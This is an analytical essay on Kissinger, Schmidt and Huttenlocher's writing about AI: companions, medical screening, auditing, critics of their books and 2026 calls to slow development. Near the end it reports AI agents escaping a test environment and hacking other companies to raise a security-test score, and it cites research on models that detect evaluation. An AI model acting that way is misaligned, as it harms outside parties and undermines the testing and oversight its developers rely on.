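The article's second example is voice assistants such as Google Home and Amazon's Alexa, which millions of households already owned in 2019. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher argue that these devices will become more intimate companions as they learn their owners' preferences and tailor their answers to them. People already named their robot vacuum cleaners and credited them with intentions, so AI could lead people to feel emotions towards it that it is "incapable of reciprocating". The article adds that in many parts of the world, digital companions rather than parents, friends or teachers may become the main source of interaction and knowledge "from early childhood onward".

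In Mind Matters, Jonathan Bartlett had dismissed much of the AlphaZero passage, but he shared the worry about children and gave it as his reason for still publishing printed books and teaching from a whiteboard.

The companions arrived, though mostly as chatbots on phones. In the spring of 2025 the American non-profit Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 and found that 72 per cent had tried an AI companion and 52 per cent used one at least a few times a month. About a third found these conversations at least as satisfying as those with friends, but 80 per cent spent more time with friends than with AI companions.

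The 72 per cent figure probably overstates the use of chatbots as companions. When the Pew Research Center surveyed American teenagers that autumn, only 64 per cent said they used chatbots of any kind, so Common Sense Media's respondents may have counted ordinary conversations with a general assistant. More than half of the teenagers in Pew's survey had used chatbots to find information or get help with schoolwork, while 12 per cent had sought emotional support or advice. So far, the forecast has been more accurate about knowledge than about intimacy. Neither survey included young children, the forecast's main concern.

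"The Metamorphosis" predicted that digital companions would spread further in Japan than in the West, because of Japan's ageing population and because Shinto attributes spirits to inanimate objects. These American figures can't test that comparison, but they suggest that companions can become popular without either condition.

In March 2025, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI reported a randomised trial of how such conversations affect people. For four weeks, 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and one of three types of conversation (personal, impersonal or open-ended), which made nine groups. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

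The assigned conditions made modest differences. Voice at first seemed better than text at reducing loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. People assigned personal conversations ended slightly lonelier than those assigned open-ended ones, but less dependent on the chatbot. How long people chose to talk mattered more. The heaviest users were lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot.

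That last result does not establish that heavier use causes loneliness. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so loneliness may have led people to use the chatbot more. Every group had a chatbot, so the trial also cannot show whether having one makes people lonelier. The trial does support the article's narrower claim, since some adults became emotionally dependent on a program built for general use.

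Character.AI sold something much closer to what the article described. Its users talk with invented characters, and many users were minors. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its chatbots. Other families also sued. The company barred under-18s from open-ended conversations in November 2025, and in January 2026 it agreed to settle several of the cases. A settlement does not determine how far the chatbot caused a death, but the attachment is hard to doubt, and it was of the one-sided kind that "The Metamorphosis" had predicted.

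Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, Futurism reported. Its users' chats became an asset it could sell, and 42 state attorneys general objected, according to TechSpot. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI says the buyer will receive user data, except the accounts and data of people under 18.

Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher foresaw a "privacy challenge", but went on to discuss governments that monitor their citizens. They did not consider that the company that owns a digital companion might fail and sell what people had confided to the companion, a risk that doesn't arise with a human friend, whose creditors have no claim on other people's secrets.

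### Five remedies

Near the end of the article the authors list five ideas they have discussed, without ranking them or promising that any would work:

- programming digital assistants to turn down questions of philosophy, above all those about what is real
- keeping people involved where misreading a pattern could do serious harm, as with X-rays
- building simulations in which AI can practise defining ambiguous human values
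- "auditing" AI and correcting it when it gets those values wrong
- founding a field of AI ethics, on the model of bioethics

The first proposal has not been adopted, and today's assistants discuss the nature of reality with anyone who asks. It also conflicts with the fear, expressed in the same paper, that AI will suppress challenging ideas, since a company would have to decide which questions were too philosophical for its customers. Work on the last proposal had begun before the paper appeared, and an annual academic conference on fairness and accountability in AI systems started in 2018. Developers do train models on human values, but they usually use people's ratings of answers or written principles, and seldom use simulations like those "The Metamorphosis" describes.

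The Swedish MASAI trial tested human involvement in medicine by randomly assigning more than 105,000 women to one of two kinds of breast-cancer screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, a program scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The second kind required 44 per cent fewer readings.

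In January 2026, the trial's researchers published results in The Lancet on interval cancers, which appear between screenings and include those that screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but the researchers had set out to show only that the new method was no worse, and they did. Screening with AI also caught 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent in the other group, without a higher rate of false alarms.

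A radiologist still looked at every image, so the trial met the article's condition with about half the human work. But it had no group in which the program decided alone, so it doesn't show how much the remaining radiologist contributed. In an experiment published in 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced readers were correct 82 per cent of the time when the rating was right, but only 46 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers were correct only 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The radiologists were fully involved, but many still deferred to the machine. An officer who has to approve a target within minutes is unlikely to do better, which is a reason to want the Shenzhen understanding to require more than a human somewhere in the process.

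Auditing has advanced most in the past few months. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI arranged for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to work inside the company within agreed limits. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

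This goes well beyond what "The Metamorphosis" proposed, because the essay never said who should do the auditing. An evaluator inside a company can question staff and examine systems before release, while an outsider with access only to the finished product cannot. But the companies chose their evaluators and set the terms. The evaluators have a right to report what they find, though they cannot make a company correct it.

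## The Age of AI (2021) and its critics

The 2019 article covers its remedies in one paragraph. *The Age of AI: And Our Human Future* (Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher, 2021) develops the whole argument over 272 pages. AlphaZero is again a leading example, and the Enlightenment is again the main historical comparison. The book also repeats, nearly word for word, the article's sentence about people who try to stop AI. In the article, such attempts would leave the future to the part of humanity "more courageous in facing the implications of its own inventiveness". In the book, they will "merely cede the future to the element of humanity courageous enough" to face those implications.

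### What the book added

The main new example is halicin, an antibiotic that Jonathan Stokes and colleagues at MIT announced in the journal Cell in 2020. They measured how well about 2,300 molecules stopped the growth of a common bacterium, trained a neural network on the results, and used it to score some 6,000 existing compounds. Halicin, a drug first studied for diabetes, was among the high scorers. It was structurally unlike known antibiotics and killed several kinds of drug-resistant bacteria.

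Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher write in *The Age of AI* that even after the discovery of halicin, people "could not articulate precisely why it worked". But the Cell paper already had a partial explanation: halicin seems to break down the difference in acidity across the cell membrane that bacteria use to produce energy. People still could not follow why the network had scored the molecule so highly. The authors treat how the drug works and why the network chose it as one mystery, and the example is weaker once the two are separated. In *The Challenge of Being Human in the Age of AI*, a Wall Street Journal essay that accompanied the book's publication, they also linked the discovery to a search through millions of compounds. Stokes's team did run a search of that size, but only after finding halicin, and it turned up other candidates.

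Two further examples were AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020.

*The Age of AI* has a chapter on network platforms, services such as Google and Facebook that use AI to choose what their users see. These services become more useful as more people join. In a passage quoted on Goodreads, the authors expect this effect to leave only a handful of leaders for each kind of product.

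*The Age of AI* also has a longer history of philosophy, which at one point helps to explain the technology. A program learns to recognise cats from the overlap among many pictures, without any ideal definition of a cat. The book calls this "Wittgenstein, not Plato", because Ludwig Wittgenstein had argued that things called by one name often share only overlapping resemblances. The larger comparisons are less useful. Donald Williams, a US Air Force major who reviewed the book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, thought its examples from Greek and Roman history could not show whether AI differs from earlier technologies that changed human behaviour.

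In the chapter on security, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher ask how a state could measure its strength when its weapons are software. Noema's *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy* quotes their question about when superiority stops being "meaningful in terms of performance". A government can count a rival's missiles and estimate how many would survive an attack, but it has no comparable way to tell how much better its own software needs to be.

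### Kissinger's warning and Kant's motto

Marc Rotenberg, founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, preferred Kissinger's 2018 view of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he recalled Kissinger's warning that AI would make larger mistakes than people do, and make them faster, and wrote that this sentiment was nowhere in the book. *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise*, in The Nation, called this criticism "mostly true" but "not entirely accurate", because some of Kissinger's gloom remains in the book.

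Rotenberg ends with Kissinger's 2018 call for a national commission and says the work is still to be done. A better reply is that the book concludes with this proposal, as the political scientist Joseph Nye (2021) notes in *Our AI Odyssey*. "The Metamorphosis" had left it out. Kissinger also remained fearful. At the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2021, he said that many human achievements had come from people who struggled with a problem for years, and that quick answers from AI might tempt people to give up that effort. He called this his deepest concern and admitted that he did not know how to prevent it.

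Rotenberg also accuses Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher of technological determinism, the belief that technology follows a fixed course to which society has to adapt. One of his quotations is misleading. He quotes them as writing that once AI outperforms people at a task, failing to use it "may appear increasingly as perverse or even negligent". His ellipsis removes the words "at least as an adjunct to human efforts", which The Nation's reviewer kept. The full sentence would allow a radiologist to go on reading every mammogram. They also write, "Humans still control it," and want people to shape AI with their values rather than simply adapt to it.

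Rotenberg's point about Kant is stronger. *The Age of AI* uses the *Critique of Pure Reason*, in which Kant describes the limits of human knowledge, to prepare readers for machines that perceive more of reality than people can. Rotenberg answers with Kant's essay on enlightenment and its motto, "Dare to know!" The two texts are compatible, because someone can accept the limits of the mind and still refuse to let others think for them. But the *Critique* doesn't support the book's claim about machines. Kant's limit applies to whatever lies beyond all possible experience. The network that found halicin learned from measurements people had made in a laboratory, so the pattern it found was within possible experience, even though people had missed it.

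### Whose interests inevitability serves

Meredith Whittaker, who left Google in 2019 after helping to organise a staff walkout, and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman criticised the politics of The Age of AI in The American Prospect (2021). They argued that Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher kept calling AI inevitable because the public had begun to see that it was not. Campaigners had won bans on facial recognition, and regulators were scrutinising large technology companies, whose growth depended on selling AI everywhere, more closely.

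Whittaker and Suchman read the book as a companion to the work of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt chaired. In March 2021 the commission recommended $40 billion of federal investment in AI and warned that China might overtake the United States. Schmidt told the Council on Foreign Relations that the annual defence law included about half of the commission's recommendations. That October he launched the Special Competitive Studies Project, which he funded himself and staffed with many people from the commission.

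Schmidt did have a financial interest in Google. According to The Nation, he still owned about 1 per cent of its stock, which would have been worth nearly $20 billion at the time. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, while Schmidt was Google's executive chairman. "The Metamorphosis" mentions the Google Home speaker, but its text never names DeepMind or Alphabet, and it refers to DeepMind's Demis Hassabis only as the founder of the company that created AlphaZero. The author note lists Schmidt's former posts at Alphabet, but readers had to know who made AlphaZero to see the connection. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher made it clearer in 2021, when they wrote "Google DeepMind" in The Wall Street Journal above a note on Schmidt's years at Google. Neither note mentions his shares.

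Whittaker and Suchman also list eight Google products and projects among the book's examples, including AlphaZero, AlphaFold, Google Translate and Google Search, and call this product placement. The best defence is that Google did much of the leading research. AlphaFold won Hassabis and John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Still, two of the book's three favourite examples came from institutions that one of its authors had led or was helping to run: AlphaZero from Google, where Schmidt had been chief executive, and halicin from MIT, where Huttenlocher was a dean. The third, GPT-3, came from OpenAI.

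Whittaker and Suchman are right that the authors give little space to discrimination by AI systems, to the people whose work those systems control, and to the energy that large models use. The authors do call concerns about bias "well-founded" in The Wall Street Journal, but then turn to what they consider the more fundamental change, the challenge to human reason. The two are hard to separate, because someone whom a program refuses a loan cannot contest the decision without knowing the reason for it. On climate, the authors mention only what AI might do to help. Schmidt later went further, urging faster AI development and dismissing climate goals, according to an October 2024 report cited by Chesterman (2025). He argued that the world would miss those goals anyway and that AI had a better chance of solving the problem.

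An author's stake in a claim is a reason to check it, but doesn't show that it is false. The bans that Whittaker and Suchman cite also concern particular uses of AI, whereas Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher were writing about its development as a whole. They draw this distinction in their essay for the book's launch: "The advancement of AI is inevitable, but its ultimate destination is not."

### Too alarmed or too vague

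Other reviewers thought the authors took AI too seriously. In Quillette's *The Case Against the Case Against AI*, a reviewer whose company sells AI for insurance claims and computer security called AI systems sophisticated counting machines that can only describe the past. He used Bertrand Russell's example of a turkey that expects food every morning because it has always been fed, until the farmer kills it for Christmas. He concluded that no machine would ever conceive "an authentically new science or technology".

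AlphaZero and the Navier–Stokes proof count against that forecast. The turkey is still a good warning about rare events. The reviewer mentions Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a computer's warning of American missiles was false. He also blames excessive reliance on a machine for the American cruiser Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. But the US Navy's inquiry found that the ship's system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, and that crew members under stress misread it and reported that the aircraft was descending.

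Nye was the book's warmest critic. He called it a "wonderfully readable introduction" and tested one of its claims. He gave GPT-3 a few words, and in less than a minute it wrote a plausible but false news story about him. He asked what would happen if programs like this flooded the last days of an election campaign. His experiment shows why AI matters to ordinary readers better than another account of AlphaZero would. In its review, *The Age of A.I* (2021), Publishers Weekly complained that AlphaZero and halicin came up "time and time again".

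Nye wished *The Age of AI* had proposed more solutions. It does recommend testing AI before anyone relies on it, along with professional certification, monitoring and audits. These recommendations count against Whittaker and Suchman's summary of its message as "Regulation is dangerous". Nye wanted stricter rules for riskier uses, with more oversight for a program that drives a car than for one that chooses videos. The European Union had put a similar principle into its draft AI law in April 2021. Schmidt told the Council on Foreign Relations that he had ridiculed the draft because it would kill the European AI industry. His remark gives readers some reason to suspect that the book's support for oversight is thin.

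Rotenberg pointed out that a clever system might behave well only while being tested. Volkswagen, for example, had programmed its cars to cut emissions when they detected an official inspection. This has become a serious problem for AI. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could tell records of tests from records of real use far better than chance, though less reliably than people could.

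Military reviewers differed about how much the book offered. Sutherlin (2023), in Joint Force Quarterly, found its description of the subject vague. Glenn (2023), in *Book Review*, thought that experts would learn little from it but that the security questions were worth their attention.

### The inevitability claim in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the employees wanted the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that became necessary. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures by 2 August, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

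A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to score higher on a security test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its training. He later said the world might have to "pace the rate of AI development".

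The letter's signers accept half of what Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher had claimed. In the text that thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they write that every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They propose slowing down together, and a prisoner's dilemma shows why that could work. Suppose that two companies each gain 3 if both go slowly and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gets nothing. Each company gains 1 more by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and end up with 1 instead of 3. Now suppose they agree to go slowly and set a penalty of 2 for anyone caught racing. If inspectors catch more than half of all cheating, the expected penalty is greater than the 1 gained by racing, so each company does better by going slowly.

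"The Metamorphosis" is therefore reasonable in warning that anyone who stops alone would cede the future, but this doesn't show that AI is unstoppable. The article overlooks agreements to stop together, which is odd because it discusses arms control a few paragraphs later. The difficulty with such agreements is detecting violations, and the signers say the tools for that do not yet exist.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a tree-like creature who takes a whole day to say hello. He has since made more specific proposals. In September 2026 he called for a slowdown, though he opposes a general pause. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed a law for the leading companies that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block dangerous training. A company would also have to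 wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors. In 2021 Whittaker and Suchman had said that calling AI unstoppable served the large companies, and Sacks was saying much the same about slowing it down. Both could be right, since a company may profit from free development at one time and strict rules at another, which is one more reason to judge claims about slowing AI on their merits.

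Nobody has stopped AI development so far, and a wait of 90 days would only delay it. But many of the people building AI no longer treat its speed as beyond human control. Schmidt's position has also shifted. In 2021 he told the Council on Foreign Relations that if machines came to think as well as people, the United States would want to get there first. By 2025, in *Superintelligence Strategy*, he and his co-authors were relying on the threat of sabotage to keep any state from building superintelligence alone. If that threat can work, the development of superintelligence can be stopped.

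### The ChatGPT essay and "Genesis"

Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher returned to the subject in February 2023 with *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution* in The Wall Street Journal. They brought back the printing press, which *The Metamorphosis* had left out. They write that printing spread human thought, while ChatGPT distils it and gives people the result without the steps that led to it.

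The essay comes closer to the critics in two ways. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher now expect control over AI to be "highly concentrated", because training one of the largest models cost more than $1 billion, and they worry about what this means for democracy. Whittaker and Suchman had accused them of ignoring this concentration of resources. They also want people to learn to question a machine's answers, which is close to the view of Kant's that Rotenberg had quoted against them. They had good reason to want this, because when they asked ChatGPT for six references on Kissinger's views of technology, only one of the titles was real, and its date was wrong.

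Other passages are careless. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher say that none of the technology's creators are addressing the problems it will cause, but they also describe how OpenAI used human feedback to reduce inappropriate answers and was considering watermarks for AI-generated content. They suggest that machines might change reality by observing it, since in quantum theory "observation creates reality". In physics, an observation is a measurement, which a simple detector can make, and an AI system that reads the detector's output adds nothing to the effect.

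Berkowitz (2023), in *The New Human-Machine World*, concluded from the essay that people would be at the mercy of systems they could not understand unless they merged their brains with computers. The next book, *Genesis*, made a related suggestion, warning that people might need to consider re-engineering themselves biologically so that machines would not leave them inferior or wipe them out (Washington Times, 2024). Kissinger died in November 2023, aged 100, and Schmidt finished the book with Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive.

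In 2021 Kissinger wanted the human mind to stay self-reliant enough to be "at least an equal partner" to AI, and he looked for a way to achieve this in how people think. *Genesis* adds the possibility of changing the body. A person altered to keep up with machines might remain their equal, but the machines' abilities would then have set the standard for what a human being needed to become.
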